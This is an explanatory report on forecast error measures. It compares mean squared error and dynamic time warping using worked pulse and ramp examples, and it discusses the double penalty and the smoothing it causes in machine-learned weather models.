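# Phase-tolerant error measures for multi-step forecasts: mean squared error, dynamic time warping and Wasserstein distance

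## Multi-step forecasts and the example used throughout

A multi-step forecast predicts the next several values of a series all at once, while a one-step forecast is a single number. The series can be anything recorded at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand or the water level of a river. The number of future steps is called the horizon, written H. For example, a weather service that gives a temperature for each hour of tomorrow issues a forecast with H = 24. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (Le Guen and Thome, 2019) describes multi-step forecasting as the prediction of a complete trajectory. "Trajectory" is a useful word here because we are interested in the path as a whole and in where its bumps fall.

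Electricity grids depend on such trajectories. Article 6 (*Information on total load*) of Regulation 543/2013 requires the operators of high-voltage networks to publish a day-ahead forecast of total demand for every market time unit, at least two hours before the day-ahead electricity market closes. H is 24 if that unit is an hour and 96 if it is a quarter of an hour. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (Rubattu, Maroni and Corani, 2023) gives a much longer example, an hourly forecast for a whole year, which has 8,760 values.

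*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) describes the common strategies for predicting H values. A recursive model predicts one step, feeds that prediction back in as input, and repeats until it has H values, so early mistakes affect later steps. The direct strategy trains H separate models, one for each step. A third strategy, confusingly also called "multi-step", uses a single model that outputs all H values together. The score of a forecast depends only on the H values, whichever strategy produced them.

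### Size, shape and timing

Suppose that a town's electricity demand climbs as people come home and peaks at 18:00. The forecast issued the day before has the right peak height and the right rise and fall, but it is an hour late, with the peak at 19:00. This is a timing error, or phase shift. If the forecast had put the peak at 18:00 but at half the height, that would have been a size error. If it had shown a broad, low hump where the real curve had a sharp spike, that would have been a shape error.

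An hour's difference in the timing of peak electricity demand can matter a good deal. Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert (2023), in *Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand*, point to its importance for scheduling power stations, for pricing schemes that charge more at the peak, and for charging and discharging batteries. The time of the peak also changes over the years. California's annual peak came at roughly 15:30 in 1998–2000 and at 17:00 in 2020–2022. Growth in solar power can cause this kind of shift.

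A pointwise error scores the town's forecast hour by hour, comparing the forecast for step t only with the outcome at step t. The late forecast is too low at 18:00 and too high at 19:00, so a pointwise error counts one misplaced peak twice, which forecasters call the double penalty. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, warn that pointwise errors may for this reason be unsuitable for the demand of single households. Their plots of Irish smart-meter data show that combined demand is fairly smooth beyond about 100 households and spiky and irregular below that. A smooth curve that is an hour late is still nearly right at most hours, but a spike that is an hour late misses the actual spike completely.

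In the BigDEAL Challenge 2022, 78 teams forecast electricity load. The organisers, Hong and Shukla (2022, *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard*), split the final into separate tracks for magnitude, timing and shape. The magnitude track used the percentage error in each day's peak. The timing track used the number of hours between the forecast peak and the real one, with penalties set out by Rubattu and colleagues. An error of one hour scores 1, errors of two to four hours score 2 per hour, and errors of five hours or more score a flat 10. The shape track divided each day's curve by its own peak and summed the absolute differences over the five hours centred on the real peak. Different teams won depending on the error measured, with Amperon first on magnitude and KIT-IAI first on both timing and shape.

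But the shape track did not isolate shape. It compared the two curves at the same clock hours, so the town's forecast, perfect in shape but an hour late, would get a shape penalty as well as its timing penalty of 1. Any pointwise comparison has this problem. Meteorologists had tried to separate these errors more cleanly long before. In *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, Hoffman and colleagues (1995) first measured how much of a forecast's error they could remove by moving the forecast to where it fits best (displacement error), then how much they could remove by changing its amplitude, and treated the rest as a residual.

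Different users care about different parts of a forecast. Ehret and Zehe (2011), in *Series distance*, imagine a meeting after a flood. The head of the dike defence team complains that the forecast peak was higher than the dike, so many people piled sandbags for nothing. The operator of a retention basin, a reservoir that holds back flood water, is content with the timing of the rise but complains that the forecast flood receded far too slowly, so storage was kept empty unnecessarily.

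The direction of a timing error also matters to these users. A forecast is early if it places the event before it really happens, and late if it places it after. The basin operator has to release water before the flood arrives, and would probably prefer a forecast that is three hours early to one that is three hours late. A battery owner may have the opposite preference. If the real peak comes at 18:00, an owner who follows an early forecast and empties the battery at 17:00 has nothing left for the peak, while one who is waiting for 19:00 still has a full battery when demand surges.

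A phase-tolerant measure penalizes timing errors less than a pointwise measure does. Candidates include dynamic time warping and its trainable versions, two kinds of Wasserstein distance, pointwise errors that allow limited shifts, and a few losses based only on shape.

### Measures, training losses and metrics

A measure scores finished forecasts, while a training loss is the quantity that a learning algorithm gradually lowers as it fits a model. Mean squared error (MSE, the average over the horizon of the squared pointwise differences) is usually used for both. Unlike a measure, a training loss must have a gradient, which the algorithm uses to determine how the loss would change if each forecast value rose or fell slightly.

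The timing score from the BigDEAL competition does not give a training algorithm a useful slope. Raising the 18:00 forecast by one kilowatt almost always leaves the hour of the forecast peak unchanged, so the score does not change either. If the 18:00 forecast keeps rising, the peak hour eventually jumps to 18:00, and the score jumps with it. Between jumps the slope is zero, so the algorithm cannot tell which way to adjust the forecast. Le Guen and Thome note that several existing measures of shape and timing fail as training losses because they are not differentiable.

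Forecasters therefore often train their models on one error measure and are scored on another. Rubattu and colleagues trained their models on squared error, although the competition scored none of its tracks that way. To work around this, Donaldson and colleagues, who finished fourth in the same competition, trained some of their models with more weight on the hours near each day's peak, using a bell-shaped curve centred on the peak hour. They then read the forecast peak off the hourly values.

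An error measure can influence how models are designed even when no model is trained on it. According to *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026), papers on long-horizon forecasting rank models by their average MSE and mean absolute error at fixed horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and model designs drift towards whatever lowers those averages. A forecast with a low average error can still miss the shape of the series. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows a forecast by the model TimesFM 2.5 that misses the spikes, the most distinctive feature of the series, yet has a mean absolute scaled error of 0.662. A value below 1 means that the forecast's errors are smaller on average than those a naive rule makes on past data.

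Forecasters call nearly all of these scores "metrics", and in the mathematical sense many of them are not. A metric in that sense has four properties, which Jain (2019), in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*, lists before showing how few of them dynamic time warping has:

1. The distance is never negative.
2. It is zero only between identical objects.
3. It is the same in both directions.
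4. It obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

Even squared error fails the last of these, the triangle inequality. The squared difference is 1 between the values 0 and 1 and 1 between 1 and 2, but 4 between 0 and 2. Taking the square root of the summed squares fixes this. Dynamic time warping has only the first and third properties. It gives a distance of zero between the different series (0,1) and (0,1,1), and its violations of the triangle inequality are not rare. In the experiments of *Faster Sequential Search with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008), 20% of triples of random-walk series violated it under one version of the distance and 15% under another, although triples of pure noise never did.

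The second property matters most for judging forecasts, because when it fails, a wrong forecast can score zero.

### The pulse example and the ramp example

We test every measure on two small sets of forecasts. In the pulse example, the horizon is eight steps and a single event of height 4 happens at step 4.

| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
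| Half height, on time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step early | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town's evening peak fits this table if step 4 is 18:00 and the values are demand above the usual level. The late forecast from before is then the pulse at step 5. The half-height pulse is wrong only in size, and the three shifted pulses are wrong only in timing. The flat forecast has the same total as the outcome, 4 units, but spreads it evenly over the eight hours, so it gives no information about when the peak occurs. The row of zeros is a forecast of no peak.

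In the ramp example, the horizon is four steps and the outcome is (0,1,2,3). One forecast, (1,2,3,4), is the same ramp one step early. *Ellipsoidal time series forecasting* (Wang, 2026) uses this forecast and outcome as an example of two series that look alike, although pointwise errors penalise the difference. The other forecast is the reversed ramp, (3,2,1,0), which has the same values as the outcome in the opposite order.

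Unlike the pulses, the early ramp is ambiguous. Its forecast is one step early, but it is also exactly 1 too high at every step, and on a straight slope a shift in time and a shift in level can produce the same values. Whether a measure should tolerate the error depends on which description is true.

Readers may find it useful to rank the forecasts by eye from best to worst before going on, first the six pulses and then the two ramps, and to write the order down. Ehret and Zehe regard visual inspection as a powerful but subjective way to weigh several qualities of a curve at once, and they designed their own measure to agree with it. Most people will probably put the reversed ramp below the early one. The pulses are harder to rank. Someone who must decide when to discharge a battery may well prefer a full pulse one hour off to a half-height pulse on time, because the half-height one might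 not look worth acting on. Someone checking whether a cable will overload at any time that evening cares about the height and hardly at all about the hour, so even the pulse three steps late is a good forecast for that purpose. The flat forecast and the row of zeros are of little use to either person, and it isn't clear which should rank lower.

### The scoring convention

Published formulas differ in ways that would spoil a comparison. MSE divides by the number of steps. Wang's formula for the squared Wasserstein distance on sorted values does too, while Jain defines dynamic time warping as the square root of an undivided sum. To put them on one scale, all squared costs below are plain sums, with no averaging and no root. For the pointwise case, with forecast ŷ and outcome y,

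$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2 = H \times \mathrm{MSE}.$$

A forecast that is wrong by 3 at one step out of eight and right elsewhere thus has a summed squared error of 9, where a paper might report an MSE of 1.125 or the square root of the sum, 3. This convention is poorly suited to comparing different horizons, since a longer forecast adds more terms, but H is fixed within each example. A measure of distance moved along the time axis has a different unit, and its values are reported in that unit.

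For each measure, this report covers how it is calculated, how much computation it takes, whether a model can be trained on it, and how it scores early or late forecasts. A pointwise error needs H comparisons, while a method that compares every forecast step with every outcome step needs H × H. At a horizon of 720, that is 720 comparisons versus 518,400, for every series on every pass through the training data. Whether a model can be trained on the measure depends on whether the measure has a usable gradient. The example forecasts test how each measure handles timing errors. The pulses one step early and one step late test whether the direction of the shift matters, the pulse three steps late tests whether the error grows with the size of the shift, and the row of zeros tests whether a near miss scores better or worse than forecasting no event.

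## Mean squared error

In the pulse example, the half-height pulse has the lowest mean squared error. It misses by 2 at one step, so its squared errors sum to 4. The flat forecast misses by 3.5 at step 4 and by 0.5 at each of the other seven steps, for a sum of 12.25 + 1.75 = 14. The row of zeros misses by 4 at one step, for a sum of 16. A full pulse at the wrong step incurs the double penalty because it misses by 4 at two steps, for a sum of 16 + 16 = 32.

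| Forecast | Summed squared error | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 4 | 0.5 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| All zeros | 16 | 2 |
| One step early | 32 | 4 |
| One step late | 32 | 4 |
| Three steps late | 32 | 4 |

A forecast pulse that is perfect except for being one hour late has twice the mean squared error of a forecast of no event, and more than twice that of a flat line, which doesn't indicate when the event will occur. It also has the same error as a pulse three hours late. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* (Lledó, Skok and Haiden, 2024) describes both faults in scores for rainfall forecasts. Point-by-point scores penalise a misplaced feature more than a missing one, and once a feature is misplaced, they do not depend on how far off it is. A forecasting centre could therefore halve its location errors without changing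 its score.

Expanding the square shows where both faults come from:

$$\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2 = \sum_t \hat{y}_t^2 + \sum_t y_t^2 - 2\sum_t \hat{y}_t\, y_t.$$

The first two sums depend only on the sizes of the forecast and the outcome, so a shift in time changes neither. The last sum, the overlap, does depend on timing, but it is zero whenever the two pulses share no step, however far apart they are. With a wider event, the error rises more gradually as the shift grows. If the outcome were (2,4,2) over steps 3 to 5, a forecast of the same shape would have a summed squared error of 16 if it were one step off, 40 if it were two steps off, and 48 if it were three or more steps off. A forecast of all zeros would have an error of 24.

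MSE treats early and late forecasts alike because a series overlaps equally with copies of itself shifted the same distance in either direction. This fails at the edge of the horizon. If the event happens at step 8, the last step, a forecast one step early has a squared error of 32. A forecast one step late has a squared error of only 16, because its pulse falls outside the window, leaving all zeros.

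Using absolute differences instead of squares does not remove the problem. The errors are then 8 for the misplaced pulses, 7 for the flat forecast, 4 for the zeros and 2 for the half-height pulse. Lledó therefore illustrates the double penalty with mean absolute error, where the forecast with a feature at the wrong place or time has a larger error than the one with no feature.

### Small shifts

When the shift is small compared with the width of the event, the error does grow with the shift. Suppose the forecast is the true curve, early by a small amount δ, so that it shows at time t what really happens at t + δ. Over such a short time the curve is nearly straight, and the forecast differs from the outcome by about δ times the slope. Squaring and averaging gives

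$$\mathrm{MSE} \approx \delta^2 \times \text{mean squared slope}.$$

Doubling a small timing error therefore quadruples the squared error, and so does doubling the steepness of the curve. On a straight line the rule is exact. The early ramp, (1,2,3,4) against (0,1,2,3), has a slope of 1 and a shift of one step, so each of the four steps contributes 1 and the summed error is 4. For a ramp twice as steep, (2,4,6,8) against (0,2,4,6), each step contributes 4 and the sum is 16. Wang cites this fourfold increase as an argument against pointwise errors, since the timing mistake is the same in both cases. Dividing each series by its standard deviation would remove the difference between these two errors, because the steeper ramp also varies twice as much. It would not help within a single series, where an hour's delay adds far more error during the steep evening climb than during the flat hours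 of the night.

The reversed ramp, (3,2,1,0), has a total squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, five times that of the early ramp. MSE therefore ranks the two ramps as most people would by eye.

In the pulse example, the rule is correct for a shift of one step but not for a shift of three. The squared step-to-step changes of the outcome sum to 32, which is the total squared error for a one-step shift. For a three-step shift, the rule gives 9 × 32 = 288, but the total squared error is still 32.

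### When a flat forecast wins

A repeating wave shows how large a timing error can get before a forecaster would score better by predicting nothing. Let the outcome be a sine wave of height A, and let the forecast be the same wave shifted by a phase angle p, where a full period is 360°. Over a whole period the square of each wave averages A²/2, and the product of the two averages (A²/2) cos p. Putting these into the expansion above gives

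$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^2}{2} - A^2\cos p = A^2(1 - \cos p).$$

A flat forecast at the average level costs A²/2. The flat forecast is better whenever cos p is below one half, which means a shift of more than 60°, or one sixth of a period. (For small p, measured in radians, the formula reduces to A²p²/2, which is the small-shift rule again.)

For a daily cycle, one sixth of a period is four hours. The mean squared error is 0.03A² for a forecast one hour late and 0.13A² for one two hours late. At four hours it reaches 0.5A², the same as for the flat line, and at twelve hours, when the forecast peak falls in the real trough, it reaches 2A². Real demand curves mix cycles of many lengths, and over whole periods their squared errors add up. If an hourly forecast is one hour late, including a component lowers the error if its period is longer than six hours and raises it if its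 period is between two hours (the shortest that hourly data can carry) and six hours. The forecaster could therefore improve the score by deleting these shorter cycles, even if they are correct apart from the one-hour delay.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for features on a globe in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. A displacement of 50 km hardly matters for a planetary wave 8,000 km long, but it is a quarter of the wavelength of a 200 km storm system. By the formula, the storm system's error is about 1,300 times that of a planetary wave of equal height. They say that leaving a feature out becomes the better strategy at a displacement of about half a wavelength, but their formula gives a sixth. At half a wavelength the error has already reached its maximum, four times that of the flat forecast.

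A forecast of features with sharp edges must be even closer to the right position to beat a flat forecast on MSE. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, consider a block of rain of height 1 next to a dry area of the same width. A forecast with a block of the right height, a fraction f of which overlaps the real one, has an MSE of 1 − f. A forecast of half height everywhere has an MSE of ¼. The sharp forecast therefore has the lower MSE only if more than three quarters of its block is in the right place. If the blocks repeated like a wave, the shift would have to be less than an eighth of a period, compared with a sixth for the smooth sine.

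If a forecast has the same mean and variance V as the outcome, and its correlation with the outcome is R, then its MSE is 2V(1 − R). A flat forecast at the mean has an MSE of V, so a forecast with the outcome's mean and variance beats it only if R is above one half. R is cos p for the shifted sine and 2f − 1 for the rain block, which gives the thresholds of a sixth of a period for the shift and three quarters for f. The misplaced pulses have a correlation of −1/7, so their MSE is more than twice that of the flat forecast.

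Goeber and Wilson show that, for a given correlation R, shrinking the forecast's variation to R times the real variation gives the lowest squared error. With a correlation of 0.8, this means flattening every peak and trough by 20%. They call this "hedging" because it improves the score without the forecaster learning anything new about the weather. For the sine wave, the best height is A cos p, so a daily cycle forecast two hours late scores best at 87% of its true height.

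### From rain maps to time series

Meteorologists ran into this problem when their models became detailed enough to simulate individual storms. A survey of verification methods by WGNE, an international working group on numerical weather models, cites Anthes (1983) as an early discussion of how to verify high-resolution models. According to *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026), interest in new verification methods grew when point-by-point comparisons on the grid failed to show the benefit of finer resolution. A fine model that forecasts a storm at its true strength but perhaps 30 km away can have a larger squared error than a coarse model that spreads the storm into a wide patch of drizzle.

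In an example from Goeber and Wilson of the UK Met Office, whether a sharp or a smooth forecast is better depends on the question. It rains in one of nine boxes on a map. The sharp forecast puts the rain in the wrong box, and the smooth one spreads the same total over four boxes, including the right one. If the question is whether it rains at all, the smooth forecast has one hit and three false alarms, while the sharp one has a miss and a false alarm. If the question is whether it rains heavily, the smooth forecast is no use, since it shows no heavy rain anywhere. They add a statistical argument for the sharp model, that it may hit the heavy rain on another day, whereas a model that never produces heavy rain will always miss it.

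The same effect appears when the displacement is in time. Owens (2018), in *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics*, examined a forecast of solar wind speed near Earth over 27 days in the autumn of 2006, when there were three fast streams. The forecast had all three at about the right speed (an average peak of 599 km/s, against 614 observed), but they arrived 1.8, 2.2 and 0.7 days early. Its MSE was 1.30 × 10⁴ km²/s², higher than the 0.98 × 10⁴ of a constant 432 km/s. The constant was the average speed over those 27 days, which no real forecaster would know in advance. It still contains no fast streams, and Owens considers it useless for almost any purpose.

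Owens also built a forecast of the solar wind's magnetic field during a storm in July 2000 by smoothing the real observations and shifting them by 18 hours, a typical timing error for such storms. This forecast was far better than anything forecasters could then produce, but every point-by-point score ranked it below a forecast of about zero field throughout. The field swings from one direction to the other during a storm, so a shift can line up a forecast peak with a real trough. In the sine-wave formula, this is where the mean squared error approaches 2A².

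### Smoothing in machine-learned weather models

When MSE is used only to score finished forecasts, the double penalty is a nuisance for people comparing models. It matters more when MSE is the training loss, because training then leads the model to hedge. Since 2022, several groups have trained neural networks on decades of past weather, and many of these models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises squared error on average is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is blurred where storms could be in many places.

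Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, showed this happening during the training of GraphCast. They split the forecast maps into waves of different lengths and measured the amplitude ratio and the coherence for each length. The amplitude ratio compares the strength of the forecast's waves with that of the real ones, and the coherence is the equivalent of a correlation. For waves about 400 km long, the amplitude ratio quickly came to match the coherence during training, and the two then moved together. This is the Goeber and Wilson result, in which the forecast's variation shrinks to R times the real variation.

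Their remedy starts from an exact rewriting of MSE. For each wavelength, let P be the power (the sum of the squared wave heights) in the forecast and in the outcome, and let C be the coherence. The squared error at that wavelength is then

$$\left(\sqrt{P_{\hat{y}}} - \sqrt{P_y}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_{\hat{y}}\,P_y}\,(1 - C).$$

The left-hand term measures the error in strength, and the right-hand term measures the error in position. But the position term also shrinks when the forecast gets weaker, so a model can reduce it by weakening the waves. Subich and colleagues prevent this by replacing the square root in the position term with the larger of the two powers. For a sine wave whose forecast height B is no larger than the true height A, the modified loss is ½(A − B)² + A²(1 − cos p), which is smallest when B = A, whatever the phase error p.

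The modified loss is no more tolerant of timing errors, since at full height it is still A²(1 − cos p), but it changes the losses of the alternatives. The pulse example shows this if one applies the loss with ordinary one-dimensional waves and counts the coherence as zero where a forecast has no power. The misplaced pulses still have a loss of 32 and the half-height pulse a loss of 4, but the loss of the flat forecast rises from 14 to 42 and that of the zeros from 16 to 48. The misplaced pulse now has a lower loss than the forecast of no event, though a pulse one step late still has the same loss as one three steps late.

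Subich and colleagues retrained an existing version of GraphCast with this loss, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They report that the finest detail the model represents realistically improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The original model's limit is the wavelength at which a five-day forecast has lost a quarter of its power, and the retrained model's is the wavelength at which the forecast starts to have too much power. Tests on tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022 are easier to interpret. The original model made the storms too weak, more so at longer range, and the retrained model largely removed this bias. The two models had equivalent errors in the storms' positions.

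Later work has found the same smoothing in other models. Garg and colleagues ran ten machine-learned weather models from 30 starting dates. All seven models trained on squared error lost small-scale variation as the forecasts went on. By day 5 they had lost more than half the power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 at about 1,300 km. The three models trained with other losses kept their small-scale variation, although one of them, Atlas, had too much. The seven differ greatly in design, which suggests that the loss caused the smoothing, but the ten models also differ in size and training data.

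*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026), from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, compares three versions of a model that forecasts UK weather on a 1.5 km grid. The versions differed in little except the training loss, which was MSE, a variant of the Subich loss, or a loss based on wavelets, which are short, localised waves. The MSE version generally had a slightly lower pointwise error than the wavelet version, most clearly for rain, but it produced diffuse, weak rain where radar showed concentrated showers. The wavelet version came closest to the real distribution of heavy rain, though all three versions underestimated the heaviest. It also generally beat the MSE version on a score that accepts a match from neighbouring grid points. Sharper forecasts do have a higher MSE. In *FastNet* (2025), another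 weather model had errors a few percent higher when trained with the Subich loss than with MSE alone.

These results complicate the comparison between machine-learned and physics-based models. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) warns that root mean squared error may unduly favour machine-learned models, because they can train on the same measure that forecasters later use to judge them. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, tried to measure this advantage. They split the squared error into a part that grows when a forecast understates the real anomaly and a part that is pure noise. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, GraphCast's lead of about 12 hours over the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF remained in the first part. For temperature near the ground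 it did not, and much of GraphCast's lead came from weaker variation in its forecasts.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and finds a similar split. Machine-learned models mostly forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better, but the evidence leans towards physics-based models for the intensity of events. In one of the studies, the model Aurora had strong squared-error scores but was the worst of the models tested at detecting atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast.

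### The case for squared error

Despite all this, MSE is a sensible default for training. Its computing time grows only in proportion to H, and it has no settings to choose. The score is zero only for a perfect forecast, and its gradient at each step is twice the difference between forecast and outcome. For the pulse one step late, the gradient is −8 at step 4 and +8 at step 5, so training raises the forecast at 18:00 and lowers it at 19:00 until the pulse is in the right place. Halfway through this correction, the forecast is 2 at both hours and the error is 8, down from 32. Because training adjusts the height at each hour instead of shifting the peak in time, the gradient is just as large when the pulse is three steps off as when it is one step off. Measures that tolerate shifts necessarily weaken this correction of timing errors.

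Smoothing can also be useful. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes it as "not necessarily a defect", because it is one reason these models predict large-scale weather well and remain stable when they use their own forecasts as input. Bonavita and Geer criticise squared error as a guide for developers, but accept that the expected total error will always be of paramount importance to forecast users.

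The strongest reason for using MSE is that many users act on each hour's value. Suppose an electricity supplier buys power for every hour in advance and pays for any difference between what it bought and what its customers use. If it buys the evening peak for 19:00 and the peak comes at 18:00, it has too little power in one hour and too much in the next. Both mistakes cost money, and a score that counted them as one would understate the loss. Squaring the errors is right only if the cost rises with the square of the error, but if the cost is proportional to the error, the supplier still pays twice. Owens accepts point-by-point scoring as a legitimate assessment, and the solar wind forecast supports this for some users. Owens found that the forecast had economic value for operators whose false alarms cost little compared with missed events, but none for those whose false alarms were costly.

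A phase-tolerant measure would be wrong for the supplier, and MSE would be wrong for someone checking whether a cable will overload at any time that evening. Many users would accept a timing error of one hour but not six. For them, a score can compare values within a window of a few steps, or align the forecast and observed curves before comparing them.

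## Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the forecast with the outcome before comparing them. The method comes from speech recognition. People vary their speed each time they say a word and stretch some sounds more than others, so playing a whole recording faster or slower does not align it with another. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, matched recordings of Japanese digits by stretching the time axis unevenly, and their basic rules for the stretching are still in use. In forecasting, DTW can match a peak forecast for 19:00 with the actual peak at 18:00, whereas a pointwise error compares each peak with the lower value at the same hour in the other series.

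### The cost table and the path

The calculation begins with a table that has a row for every forecast step and a column for every outcome step. The cell in row i and column j holds the squared difference between the two values:

$$c(i,j) = (\hat{y}_i - y_j)^2.$$

The summed squared error is the total of the diagonal cells, where i = j. DTW instead adds up the cells along a warping path from (1,1) to (H,H). Each move along the path goes one row down, one column across, or both. The path therefore never goes backwards in time or skips a step, so it matches every value in each series with at least one value in the other. The DTW distance is the smallest total over all such paths.

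Even short series have many paths: 63 in a table of 4 by 4 cells, and 48,639 in one of 8 by 8. Sakoe and Chiba found the cheapest without listing them all. Let D(i,j) be the cost of the cheapest path from the first corner to cell (i,j). The last move into that cell came from above, from the left or diagonally, so

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1)\}.$$

A program fills in the table row by row and reads the distance from the last cell. To recover the path, it starts at that cell and repeatedly moves back to the neighbour with the smallest value.

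The full table for the early ramp, (1,2,3,4) against (0,1,2,3), shows the running total D in each cell, with the cell's own cost in brackets and the path in bold.

| Forecast value | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** (1) | **1** (0) | 2 (1) | 6 (4) |
| 2 | 5 (4) | 2 (1) | **1** (0) | 2 (1) |
| 3 | 14 (9) | 6 (4) | 2 (1) | **1** (0) |
| 4 | 30 (16) | 15 (9) | 6 (4) | **2** (1) |

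The DTW distance is 2, half the squared error of 4. The path pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, so the only error comes from the ends, where the forecast's 4 and the outcome's 0 have no equal value to pair with.

Dynamic time warping does not reduce the error of the reversed ramp, (3,2,1,0), because it can stretch a series but cannot reorder it. The first cell pairs 3 with 0 and the last pairs 0 with 3, which adds 9 each. Between them, the forecast has to go from above the outcome to below it, which adds at least 1 on either side of the crossing. The minimum total is 20, the same as the squared error.

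Sakoe and Chiba preferred a variant of the plain recursion that counts each diagonal move twice and divides the total by the combined length of the two series. Every path then has the same total weight, and the diagonal path gives the MSE. Under this formula, the early ramp has a distance of 0.375, compared with an MSE of 1. The pulses that had zero distance under the plain recursion still have zero distance.

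### Free shifts

In the pulse example, DTW removes the double penalty completely.

| Forecast | Summed squared error | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| One step early | 32 | 0 |
| One step late | 32 | 0 |
| Three steps late | 32 | 0 |
| Half height, on time | 4 | 4 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 14 |
| All zeros | 16 | 16 |

Dynamic time warping matches the late pulse with the real one, and the zeros on either side with other zeros. The scores of the last three forecasts do not change, because the real pulse of 4 must still be matched with something, and the closest values in those forecasts are 2, 0.5 and 0. A full pulse an hour late now scores better than the half-height pulse and much better than the forecast of no event.

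But DTW gives the same score to a pulse three hours late, a pulse one hour late and a perfect forecast, so cutting the timing error from three hours to none would not improve the score. The score is also the same whether the pulse is early or late. Squared error does not reward being nearly on time either, since its sum is 32 for every misplaced pulse in the table. That is the worst score in the table, while DTW gives the same pulses the best.

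In *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime*, Boneh, Golan and Kociumaka (2026) state that the distance between two strings of letters is zero if and only if the strings become identical when every run of equal letters is shortened to a single copy. The same rule holds for numerical series with squared differences, because the squared difference between two values is zero only when they are equal.

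The outcome in the pulse example shortens to (0,4,0). So does any forecast with a single block of 4s that begins at step 2 or later and ends at step 7 or earlier. There are 21 such forecasts, and only one of them is right. The one with the longest block, from step 2 to step 7, predicts 24 units of energy where the town used 4 and has a squared error of 80, yet its DTW distance is zero. A DTW distance of zero is good enough for checking whether a cable will overload, but not for the battery owner or the electricity supplier.

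### The ends of the horizon

Dynamic time warping does penalize a shift that moves a pulse to the first or last step. The path must start at (1,1) and finish at (H,H), so it always pairs the two first values with each other and the two last values with each other. If the forecast puts the pulse at step 8, the last cell pairs 4 with 0 and adds 16 to the score. The real pulse at step 4 is then best paired with a zero, which adds another 16, because stretching the forecast pulse back to meet it would bring the total to 64. The score is therefore 32, the same as under squared error, whereas a forecast pulse at step 7 scores 0.

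When the real event falls on the last step, the result is milder but still odd. A forecast one step early has a DTW distance of 16, the same as a forecast of no event. Its pulse matches the real one, but its final zero is also paired with the real pulse.

Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978) wrote in *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition* that the method assumes two speech recordings start and end at exactly matching points, which is hard to satisfy in practice. A recording of a word at least has a natural beginning and end, whereas a forecast window usually begins at midnight or whenever the forecaster ran the model, and an event can fall across either edge.

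### Too much freedom in the middle

Between the ends, a single value may be matched to any number of values in the other series. Sakoe and Chiba noted that in speech, a brief moment in a consonant could happen to match an entire steady vowel. To prevent this, they added a slope constraint, which requires some diagonal moves after each run of sideways ones. In its middle setting, the path must move diagonally after each sideways move before it can go sideways again in the same direction. Under that rule, the pulse one step late still has a distance of zero, but the pulse three steps late no longer does, because the path has too little room left to return to the last corner.

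Because of this freedom, DTW can also treat an error in level as an error in time. Suppose the ramp looks early only because the forecaster overestimated demand by 1 throughout the climb. Over a climb of 100 steps, the summed squared error is 100, but the DTW distance is still 2. A supplier who bought power based on that forecast would have paid for an extra unit in each hour of the climb.

Warping does not reduce the same error on flat stretches. Adding 1 to every value of the pulse forecasts gives a DTW value of 8 for the pulse on time, 9 for the pulse one step late and 11 for the pulse three steps late. The value rises slightly with the delay because the warping path passes through more cells, each of which now adds 1. The amount a bias adds to the DTW value therefore depends on the local shape of the curve.

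Warping can reduce the error more when the series are noisy. Suppose the outcome alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 for 24 hours and the forecast alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, so that it is wrong every hour. Its summed squared error is 24, compared with 6 for a flat forecast of 0.5. Under DTW the flat forecast still scores 6, but the alternating one scores only 2, because shifting it by one step lines up everything except the two ends. A forecaster can therefore lower squared error by smoothing away detail that is hard to time, but can sometimes lower DTW by inventing detail of about the right size.

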